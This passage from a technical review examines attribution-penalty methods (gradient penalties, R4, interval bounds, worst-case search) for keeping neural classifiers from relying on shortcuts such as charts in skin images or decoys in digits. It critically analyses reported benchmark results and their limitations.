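When inputs range from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 is strong, but it leaves the copies with 99.6% of the weight. Reducing their share to 9% would require a standard deviation of 10.

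The proof also leaves out the loss on unperturbed examples, which is part of the training objective. The copies predict the label perfectly on those examples. Including this loss with equal weight raises their share from 91% to 95%.

In a linear model, training on the exact worst case would avoid this weakness, because the worst change moves all the copies in the same direction. If the copies have a total weight of $W$, independent noise typically shifts the output by $sW/\sqrt{D}$, but the worst change shifts it by $\kappa W$ regardless of the number of copies. In a deep network, the search may fail to find the worst change, and interval bounds may greatly overestimate its effect.

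### Bounding the gradient throughout a region

Ghitu and colleagues extend the gradient penalty from the training point to a region around it. Their method, R4 (short for "robustly right for the right reasons"), adds this term to the label loss:

$$\lambda \max_{\|\xi\| \le \epsilon} \bigl\| m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi) \bigr\|_2 .$$

It is the length of the largest masked gradient at any setting of the marked features within a distance $\epsilon$ of their actual values.

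A small maximum guarantees a small change in output, by the mean value theorem. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two inputs in the region that differ only in the marked features, and let the masked gradient have a length of at most $d$ throughout. Define $h(t) = f(x + t(x' - x))$, the output along the straight line between them. For some $t$ between 0 and 1,

$$f(x') - f(x) = h'(t) = \nabla f\bigl(x + t(x' - x)\bigr) \cdot (x' - x).$$

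Only the marked part of the gradient contributes, since the other entries of $x' - x$ are zero. Therefore

$$|f(x') - f(x)| \le d\,\|x' - x\| .$$

A ReLU network has kinks where the derivative does not exist, but integrating the gradient along the line gives the same bound.

Ghitu and colleagues state a looser bound, $d\|\epsilon\|(1 + \tfrac12\|\epsilon\|)$. Their proof includes a second-order term, and they claim that a limit on the gradient also limits the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. This is not true in general, since the slope of $0.01\sin(100x)$ never exceeds 1 but its second derivative reaches 100. Their inequality still holds because the mean value bound is smaller and does not need the extra term.

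The earlier images with and without a chart are about 35 apart. To guarantee that the output differs by less than 0.1, the masked gradient must be shorter than 0.0028 at every point between them.

#### Three approximations

Finding the exact maximum is intractable, so Ghitu and colleagues propose three substitutes. Rand-R4 samples random settings of the marked features and keeps the worst. Adv-R4 searches for the worst setting with gradient steps. Both methods can underestimate the maximum, so neither gives a guarantee. In the two-ReLU example, Adv-R4 never moves from its starting point, because its steps depend on the second derivative, which is zero everywhere except at the kinks.

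Cert-R4 calculates an upper limit with a technique from *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022). The technique pushes intervals forward through the network and then backward through the gradient calculation, which takes about as much compute as four forward passes. A ReLU that is off throughout the range has a slope of 0, one that is always on has a slope of 1, and any other has a slope somewhere from 0 to 1. For $x_2$ between 0 and 1, both ReLUs in the example switch between off and on, so the calculated bounds on the gradient are −1 and 1, although the true gradient is 0 or 1. For $x_2$ between 0 and 0.2, both are off, and the intervals prove that the gradient is exactly zero.

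Wicker and colleagues wanted explanations that an attacker cannot manipulate, so they penalise the width of the gradient interval. A width of zero means that the gradient is constant, but it can still be large. For example, the function $x_1 + x_2$ has a width of zero and depends fully on $x_2$. The formulas for the three R4 substitutes have the same limitation, because they measure how far the gradient moves from its value at the training example, whereas the R4 objective concerns its size. Also penalising the masked gradient at the example fixes this. If the masked gradient has length $g$ there and moves by at most $w$, its length never exceeds $g + w$.

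The gradient is a better guide to what a network uses when the network is nearly linear. Wicker and colleagues altered the labels in two financial datasets so that networks learned to favour one group. This bias was easier to see in the gradients of networks trained with their penalty than in those of other networks.

The certified ranges were narrow. On small images of skin conditions, training with the penalty lowered accuracy by 5% and gave useful certificates for changes of up to 0.025 in each colour value, whereas a chart can change a colour value by 20 times as much. Other training methods gave no useful certificates.

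Ghitu and colleagues also argue that R4 handles many marked features better than interval training does. For a linear model with $k$ marked features, they bound the length of the marked weights under interval training by $\sqrt{k}\,\tau/\epsilon$, where $\tau$ is the largest change in output within the range. The $\sqrt{k}$ appears only because they move one feature at a time. Moving the features together can change the output by at least $\epsilon$ times the length of the weights, so that length is at most $\tau/\epsilon$ for any $k$. R4, like the plain gradient penalty, is weaker when the weight is spread over many copies.

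#### Certified fragility

Ghitu and colleagues report the fragility of the marked features, which is the average width of the certified gradient interval for those features. The figure in brackets is the ratio of this fragility to that of the unmarked features. The first two datasets contain artificial coloured or grey patches that reveal the label.

| Training | Digits with patches | Skin images with patches | ISIC | Plant leaves |
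|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 497 (1.50) | 6,742 (0.85) | 0.42 (0.93) | 4,011 (0.91) |
| Gradient penalty | 4.35 (0.57) | 5,763 (0.99) | 0.0017 (0.84) | 4,520 (0.97) |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 3.43 (0.54) | 2,892 (0.79) | 2.88 (0.94) | 1,105 (0.90) |
| Rand-R4 | 2.10 (0.34) | 3,790 (1.00) | 1.39 (0.87) | 1,286 (0.98) |
| Adv-R4 | 2.02 (0.32) | 3,505 (0.99) | 0.40 (0.89) | 1,788 (0.73) |
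| Cert-R4 | 0.93 (0.02) | 1.30 (0.003) | 0.90 (0.84) | 89.4 (0.91) |

Cert-R4 does best on the two datasets with artificial patches. On the skin images, the fragility of the marked features falls from thousands to 1.3, while that of the unmarked features remains at 454. But the comparison favours Cert-R4, because its training minimises the same kind of interval that the table reports. The large figures for other methods may partly reflect loose bounds rather than gradients that vary that much.

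On the ISIC images the plain gradient penalty has by far the lowest fragility, but its fragility for unmarked features is almost as low, at 0.002. Ghitu and colleagues conclude that this network learns poorly from every part of the image. A classifier that always gave the same answer would have a fragility of zero. Cert-R4's fragility of 0.90 is higher than ordinary training's and would guarantee little about a whole chart. Even if 0.90 were the length of the entire vector of widths, the masked gradient were zero at the image itself, and the interval held all the way to an image 35 away, the mean value bound would still allow the output to change by about 32.

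Network size further limits the certified version, Cert-R4. Ghitu and colleagues report only the sampling and search versions of R4 for their two large pre-trained networks, ResNet-18 for photographs and BERT for text. They note that interval bounds become vacuous on large architectures. Even on their smaller networks, Cert-R4's accuracy dropped quickly when they changed the number of layers.

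## Do shortcuts persist after attribution penalties when the data shift?

When a shortcut stops matching the label, networks trained with an attribution penalty usually do better than networks trained without one, but they often still rely partly on the shortcut. In experiments on handwritten digits, the penalty restored full accuracy when the shortcut was a small grey square in a corner. When the shortcut filled half of the image, the penalised network still misclassified more than half of the images of the digit it classified worst. A low score on shifted data can also have other causes, so the interpretation of each result depends on whether its test set can separate the effect of the shortcut from those causes.

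### A small square in the corner

The best result for the penalty comes from Ross and colleagues, who used digits with a grey corner square like the one described earlier. In training, the square's shade was $255 - 25y$ for the digit $y$, from white for 0 to dark grey for 9. In the test images, the shade was random. Their small network reached 96% test accuracy on digits without squares. With squares, it reached 99.6% in training but 55% in testing. If it was 10% accurate on test images where it followed the square and 96% accurate on the rest, where it followed the digit, then it followed the square on about 48% of them. Training with the gradient penalty restored test accuracy to the level for digits without squares.

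The penalty alone does not guarantee this result. In training, every 3 had the shade for 3, so the penalty was never applied to a 3 with the shade for 7. The network could have responded strongly to such a mismatch, as the earlier model $x_1 + 5(x_2 - x_1)^2$ does, but the recovered accuracy shows that it rarely did. Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting later got the same recovery with a convolutional network.

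The square's small size probably helped. Changing its shade moves 16 pixel values by at most 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, a distance of about 3.5. In the earlier skin example, the images with and without a chart were about 35 apart. Since the curvature bound grows quadratically with distance, the same curvature allows a change about a hundred times larger for the chart. The test also keeps a square in a corner of every image, so it does not measure how the network responds when the square is missing or elsewhere.

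Ross and colleagues ran a second test on a table of 100 rows, each joining four measurements of an iris flower to 30 measurements of a breast tumour. Either set could predict the label. Without a penalty, average accuracy was 92%, and it fell to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test rows. Networks with a penalty on the flower measurements had almost the same accuracy whether or not the test rows included them. A developer could achieve this more simply by deleting the four flower columns, but the result confirms that the penalty can shift a network from one set of inputs to another.

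They also tried their procedure for finding masks without an expert. On the digits with squares, one round was enough to recover the accuracy for digits without squares, but by the last round some networks had started to use the squares again.

### A decoy that fills half of the image

Heo and colleagues made the digit test harder because earlier methods had all done equally well on the version that Rieger and colleagues used. Each image in the harder version has a digit in one half and a coloured decoy in the other, in random order. In the test images, the decoy indicates a different digit, so a network that always follows the decoy gets every image wrong.

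The table gives mean accuracies in per cent over three training runs. It includes results for their classifiers of healthy and diseased plant leaves, which they tested after replacing the laboratory background with a uniform colour.

| Training | Digits, average | Digits, worst digit | Leaves, worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.1 | 10.5 | 54.8 |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5 | 46.2 | 68.2 |
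| Contextual decomposition penalty | 14.5 | 10.0 | 54.2 |
| Random noise on marked pixels | 29.5 | 19.5 | 64.5 |
| Worst-case search | 67.6 | 51.4 | 78.5 |
| Interval bounds | 68.1 | 47.6 | 73.8 |
| Worst-case search and gradient penalty | 96.9 | 95.8 | 76.7 |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 96.9 | 95.0 | 80.1 |

The gradient penalty clearly helped with the digits, but much less than the two combined methods did. One reason may be that the decoy has many more marked inputs than the grey square: 1,176, half of the network's 2,352 colour values, compared with 16. By the earlier calculation for a linear model, that makes the penalty about 74 times weaker.

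The combined methods need both the penalty and the worst-case search. When Heo and colleagues kept the search but reduced the penalty weight from 1 to 0.0001, accuracy on the worst digit fell from 95.8% to 57.2%. When they kept the penalty weight at 1 but reduced the search range from 3 to 0.1, it fell to 30.0%. The search covers large changes to the decoy, and the penalty restrains many small weights that the search does not fully suppress. On the skin images, the combination took seven times as long as ordinary training, compared with 2.3 times for the gradient penalty alone.

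Not every attribution method works in a penalty. Contextual decomposition gave no improvement on the digits. Penalizing the attention maps of a small vision transformer raised average accuracy from 10.0% to 19.0% but left accuracy on the worst digit at 8.1%. The same transformer reached 37.4% on the worst digit when the worst-case search replaced the attention penalty.

Two details make the gradient penalty's 46.2% figure less certain. First, Heo and colleagues report results for six penalty weights from 5 to 1,000, and accuracy on the worst digit ranges from 21.5% to 36.2%, all below 46.2%. They may have obtained the higher figure with a penalty weight of 1, which is not among the six, or with a different amount of weight decay. Second, the entry for a weight of 10 matches the result of a different method, gDRO, down to the standard deviations, which suggests a copying error.

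Second, like Zhang and colleagues in their X-ray experiments, they chose the settings using validation images in which the shortcut already conflicted with the label. A developer with only the original data might therefore get worse results.

### Why a tiny gradient and a large one gave the same accuracy

In the digit experiment, the median gradient over the decoy was 0.0023 with the gradient penalty and 6.7 with interval bounds. Yet after the shift, the two networks' accuracies on the worst digit were 46.2% and 47.6%, a difference no larger than the variation between training runs.

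Part of the explanation is scale. Rescaling the logits changes every gradient without changing any predicted class, so the size of the decoy's gradient is hard to interpret without comparing it to the digit's. The median ratios between the two, 0.26 with the gradient penalty and 0.05 with interval bounds, imply typical gradients over the digit of roughly 0.009 and 134. The penalised network's output was therefore barely sensitive to small changes in either half of the image, at least at the training examples where Heo and colleagues measured the gradients.

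The ratio does not predict the accuracies either, since the network with the much lower ratio did hardly any better. A ratio of gradients compares equally small steps in the two halves, but the shift replaces the whole decoy. If the decoy moves four times as far as the digit evidence that separates two classes, a ratio of 0.26 gives a relative effect of about 1, which is enough to offset the digit, while a ratio of 0.05 gives only 0.2. This calculation also assumes that the gradients stay the same as the decoy changes, which measurements at the training images cannot confirm.

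Low accuracy may also mean that the network learned the digit poorly, even if it barely responds to the decoy. Heo and colleagues suspect that the penalised network was over-smoothed, but they think interval training kept more information about the digit and did not fully suppress the decoy. Combining the methods gave 96.9% accuracy, so the digits were learnable in this setting, but this result doesn't show why either method failed on its own.

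The errors could show which account is right. The penalised network misclassified 27.5% of the test images on average. It would choose the decoy's digit in about 3% of images if the decoy had no influence and the errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, and in 27.5% if the decoy caused every error. Another test would be to pair the same digits with matching decoys. Accuracy would stay near 72.5% if the network had learned the digits poorly, and would rise if it was using the decoy. Heo and colleagues report neither comparison.

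### What accuracy on the skin images can show

A classifier that relies on charts will tend to label benign lesions without a chart as malignant, and a test on the original ISIC photographs can measure this error. Since no cancer in the archive appears beside a chart, the same test cannot measure how often a chart makes the classifier miss a cancer.

Heo and colleagues report the accuracy for each group. The last column, which is not in their paper, averages the two groups without charts.

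| Training | Benign, no chart (%) | Benign, with chart (%) | Malignant (%) | Mean without charts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.9 | 96.5 | 79.6 | 67.8 |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1 | 99.0 | 63.2 | 65.2 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 72.1 | 98.9 | 62.2 | 67.2 |
| Worst-case search | 65.4 | 99.0 | 71.7 | 68.6 |
| Interval bounds | 68.4 | 98.5 | 67.7 | 68.1 |
| Worst-case search and gradient penalty | 69.6 | 98.8 | 70.4 | 70.0 |
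| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 66.6 | 99.6 | 68.9 | 67.8 |

With the gradient penalty, accuracy on benign lesions without a chart rose by 11.2 points, but the network missed 36.8% of the cancers, compared with 20.4% after ordinary training. The exact size of this increase in missed cancers is uncertain, because accuracy on cancers varied between the three runs with a standard deviation of 11.3 points.

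Both changes mean that the network labelled more chart-free images benign, whether or not they were. The mean for the two groups shows no improvement in separating benign from malignant lesions. A developer could get a similar trade-off from the ordinary network by raising the probability threshold for labelling a lesion malignant.

The shift towards "benign" is still what we would expect if the network had stopped treating the absence of a chart as a sign of cancer, but we cannot tell from the group accuracies whether that happened or the threshold simply changed. Even the best combination, worst-case search with the gradient penalty, raised the mean by only 2.2 points. The table's rows for contextual decomposition and interval bounds are also less reliable, because the overall averages that Heo and colleagues report for these methods are 3 to 4 points lower than the averages of their group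 figures.

Rieger and colleagues reported better results for contextual decomposition than for the gradient penalty on this archive. Heo and colleagues point out that this comparison used a pre-trained VGG network and measured F1 and AUC instead of worst-group accuracy. Their own study used a smaller network without pre-training. The two studies therefore differ in too many ways to show which penalty is better.

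#### Removing the chart

The accuracy gap between benign lesions with and without a chart also suggests that the model still depends on the chart. The gap was 40.6 points after ordinary training and 31.9 points with the gradient penalty. The lower scale of the images with charts, noted earlier, could also explain this gap. If so, accuracy should stay high when the chart is removed from the same image.

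Heo and colleagues tested this for three of the other methods by replacing each chart with its mean value, which makes it look like skin:

| Training | Benign, chart present (%) | Same images, chart replaced (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case search | 99.0 | 62.2 |
| Interval bounds | 98.5 | 81.6 |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 99.6 | 82.5 |

With worst-case search, accuracy fell to about its level on benign images that never had a chart (65.4%). For this network, the chart seems to explain nearly all of the difference, rather than the scale of the images. With interval bounds, accuracy after the replacement stayed well above its level on images that never had a chart (68.4%), so both explanations may be partly right.

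All three networks therefore seem to have kept some of the shortcut, even though their training was meant to make them robust to changes in the chart. The size of the effect is uncertain because the standard deviations after replacement range from 9.5 to 17.0 points and there was no negative control to measure the effect of the artificial patch of skin. The comparison also leaves out the network trained with the gradient penalty alone, so it does not show how much that network used the charts.

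### Small and large changes to a background

The leaf experiments allow a closer look at how the benefit of a penalty depends on the size of the shift. Heo and colleagues added increasingly strong random noise to the background and measured accuracy on the worse of the two classes:

| Training | Noise level 1 (%) | Noise level 10 (%) | Noise level 30 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.5 | 38.1 | 22.0 |
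| Gradient penalty | 66.1 | 53.4 | 34.8 |
| Worst-case search and gradient penalty | 67.2 | 60.6 | 50.8 |

At the lowest level, the gradient penalty did almost as well as the combined method. At the highest level, it was 16 points behind, and its average accuracy over the two classes was 56.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This pattern is consistent with the penalty controlling the output only near the training images, but does not prove it, because a generally weaker classifier could also deteriorate faster.

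A network can be less sensitive to the background than another and still be less accurate when the background changes. On the six ImageNet classes mentioned earlier, noise outside the object lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 8.9 points, from 96.4% to 87.5%. The network with the gradient penalty lost only 6.1 points, but it fell from 88.3% to 82.2%. With the worst-case search added to the penalty, accuracy fell only from 94.6% to 93.8%.

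### Results on six datasets

Ghitu and colleagues compared the gradient penalty with R4, their method for limiting the gradient throughout a region, on six datasets. Three contain artificial shortcuts, including a small corner patch on digits, like the one in the original experiment by Ross and colleagues, and coloured patches in the corners of skin images. In both of these datasets, the link between patch and label does not hold in the test images.

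The third dataset consists of film reviews. In training, every positive review begins with the word "spielberg" and every negative one with "jonah". In the test reviews, one of the two words appears at a random position, regardless of the label. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent, except for the ImageNet row, which shows relative core sensitivity multiplied by 100. The last column gives the best of the three versions of R4 on each dataset, which somewhat favours the method.

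| Dataset | Ordinary | Gradient penalty | Interval bounds and gradient penalty | Best R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with corner patch | 22.4 | 85.4 | 88.1 | 94.7 (certified) |
| Skin images with patches | 48.4 | 68.3 | 70.1 | 78.1 (certified) |
| Film reviews | 0.1 | 64.7 | – | 83.0 (search) |
| ISIC | 51.7 | 63.0 | 70.9 | 78.2 (random) |
| Plant leaves | 52.5 | 64.8 | 76.0 | 82.3 (certified) |
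| ImageNet, six classes | 48.5 | 51.6 | – | 68.5 (search) |

The gradient penalty improved on ordinary training in every row, and at least one version of R4 did better still. On the digits, the penalty's 85.4% cannot be compared with the 46.2% in the experiment by Heo and colleagues, because the shortcut fills a small patch in one dataset and half the image in the other. Both papers call their dataset Decoy-MNIST.

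Some of the improvements are uncertain. Results with the penalty had a standard deviation of about 20 points between runs on both the film reviews and the leaves. On the ISIC images, worst-group accuracy rose by 11 points but average accuracy fell from 82.0% to 72.5%, a trade-off similar to the one in the earlier skin experiment. On the film reviews, the ordinary network averaged 50.0% accuracy and scored 0.1% in the worst group. A network that always follows the added word could produce these figures, but so could one that gives every review the same label.

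#### Penalty or weight decay?

The comparison also doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the attribution penalty, because the ordinary networks had no regularisation, whereas the loss with the gradient penalty also includes weight decay. To test the role of the masks, Ghitu and colleagues varied the share of training images that had a mask and left the other settings unchanged. Worst-group accuracy barely changed for any method that used weight decay.

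On the digits, accuracy with the gradient penalty depended on the strength of weight decay, not on the share of masks. If that share went down to zero, as it apparently did, weight decay worked as well without the penalty as with it. Ghitu and colleagues suspect that weight decay is the main protection against shortcuts in many earlier methods, or at least an indispensable part of it. In another experiment, they reduced weight decay in proportion to the number of masks. The gradient penalty became much less effective as masks became rarer, but the weaker weight decay could explain that decline.

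Other experiments show that the penalty itself can make a difference. Ross and colleagues used the same weight decay with and without the penalty, so weight decay cannot explain their recovery from 55%. In the comparison by Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting, correct masks improved accuracy far more than arbitrary ones. The certified version of R4 also depended on masks. On the digits, without weight decay, it kept its accuracy with a small share of the masks but failed with none.

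Ghitu and colleagues also deliberately made the masks inaccurate. Enlarging them harmed R4 most, because the larger masks covered useful parts of the image. Shrinking them had little effect. A model can in principle use the uncovered edge of a patch as a proxy for the rest, but in these experiments this did not restore much of the shortcut.

### When the shift does not involve the marked features

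In the experiments so far, the shift changed the marked feature or its relation to the label. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, studied a different kind of shift in networks that answer questions about images. The network receives a list of detected objects, and annotations identify which of them matter for each question. To create the shift, the researchers grouped questions by their first few words and divided each group unevenly between the original and the shifted data. This changes the mix of questions and answers but does not specifically change the unimportant objects.

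On generated images of simple shapes, they compared an attribution penalty with the more direct approach of training the network to give the same output when unimportant objects change. They measured invariance as the share of cases in which adding unimportant objects to the important ones left the answer the same. Their own method, VISFIS, combines the attribution penalty with three other training goals: the network should answer correctly from the important objects alone, be uncertain when it sees only unimportant ones, and have attributions that match the annotations.

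| Training | Accuracy, original mix (%) | Accuracy, shifted mix (%) | Invariance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4 | 36.8 | 77.9 |
| Attribution penalty | 71.4 | 38.9 | 76.3 |
| Same output when unimportant objects change | 71.2 | 35.9 | 93.1 |
| VISFIS | 72.8 | 43.8 | 91.7 |

The attribution penalty raised accuracy on the shifted questions by 2.1 points without raising invariance, while the direct approach raised invariance by 15 points without improving that accuracy. Better accuracy after a shift is therefore evidence of invariance only if the shift changes the feature in question. Ferreira and colleagues' sentiment classifiers also improved on outside reviews with almost no change in some attributions.

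The benefit of the simplest penalty was also hard to reproduce. Ying and colleagues tested an earlier method that penalises the squared input gradients of unimportant objects. On three datasets, models trained with this method had accuracies of 37.5%, 32.0% and 28.7% after the shift, compared with 36.8%, 31.8% and 28.8% for ordinary training. These differences are within the margin of error.

Earlier research found that supervising attributions improved such networks even when the annotations were random, which suggests that the training procedure caused the improvement. Ying and colleagues therefore repeated VISFIS with random annotations. Accuracy on the shifted questions about shapes fell to 33.3%, lower than with ordinary training, so the improvement from VISFIS did depend on correct annotations.

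#### Do measures of good reasoning predict accuracy after a shift?

Ying and colleagues then asked whether a developer could use invariance and similar measures to predict which networks would perform well after the shift. They calculated each network's invariance, its accuracy with only the important objects, and its uncertainty with only the unimportant ones, all on the original mix of questions. They fitted a statistical model to 90 networks, tested its predictions on 10 others, and repeated this 10,000 times, splitting the networks differently each time.

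| Information used to predict accuracy after the shift | Correlation on held-out networks |
|---|---|
| Invariance | 0.157 |
| Accuracy on original mix | 0.863 |
| Accuracy on original mix and all three measures | 0.852 |
| Accuracy on original mix and average confidence | 0.907 |

Adding the three measures to ordinary accuracy did not improve the predictions. Even on the networks used for fitting, the correlation rose only from 0.870 to 0.874. Average confidence was more useful for this type of network, but it did not help with a second type.

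Ying and colleagues conclude that they cannot recommend these measures for predicting accuracy on shifted data. But an invariance test may still be useful for deciding whether a network uses a particular feature. A network can depend on an irrelevant object and lose little accuracy when only the mix of questions changes. Invariance to irrelevant objects might matter much more if the objects themselves changed.

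Agreement between attributions and human annotations also predicted accuracy poorly by itself, with a correlation across networks of only 0.14 and a margin of error of 0.19. Ying and colleagues examined 4 million individual predictions and found that agreement mattered only when the attribution was faithful, meaning it correctly described what the network used. They measured faithfulness by removing the highlighted objects, or keeping only those, and recording how the network's confidence changed. Among the most faithful attributions, a prediction had about a 90% chance of being correct when agreement was highest and about 12.5% when it was lowest. Among the least faithful attributions, agreement had almost no relation to accuracy.
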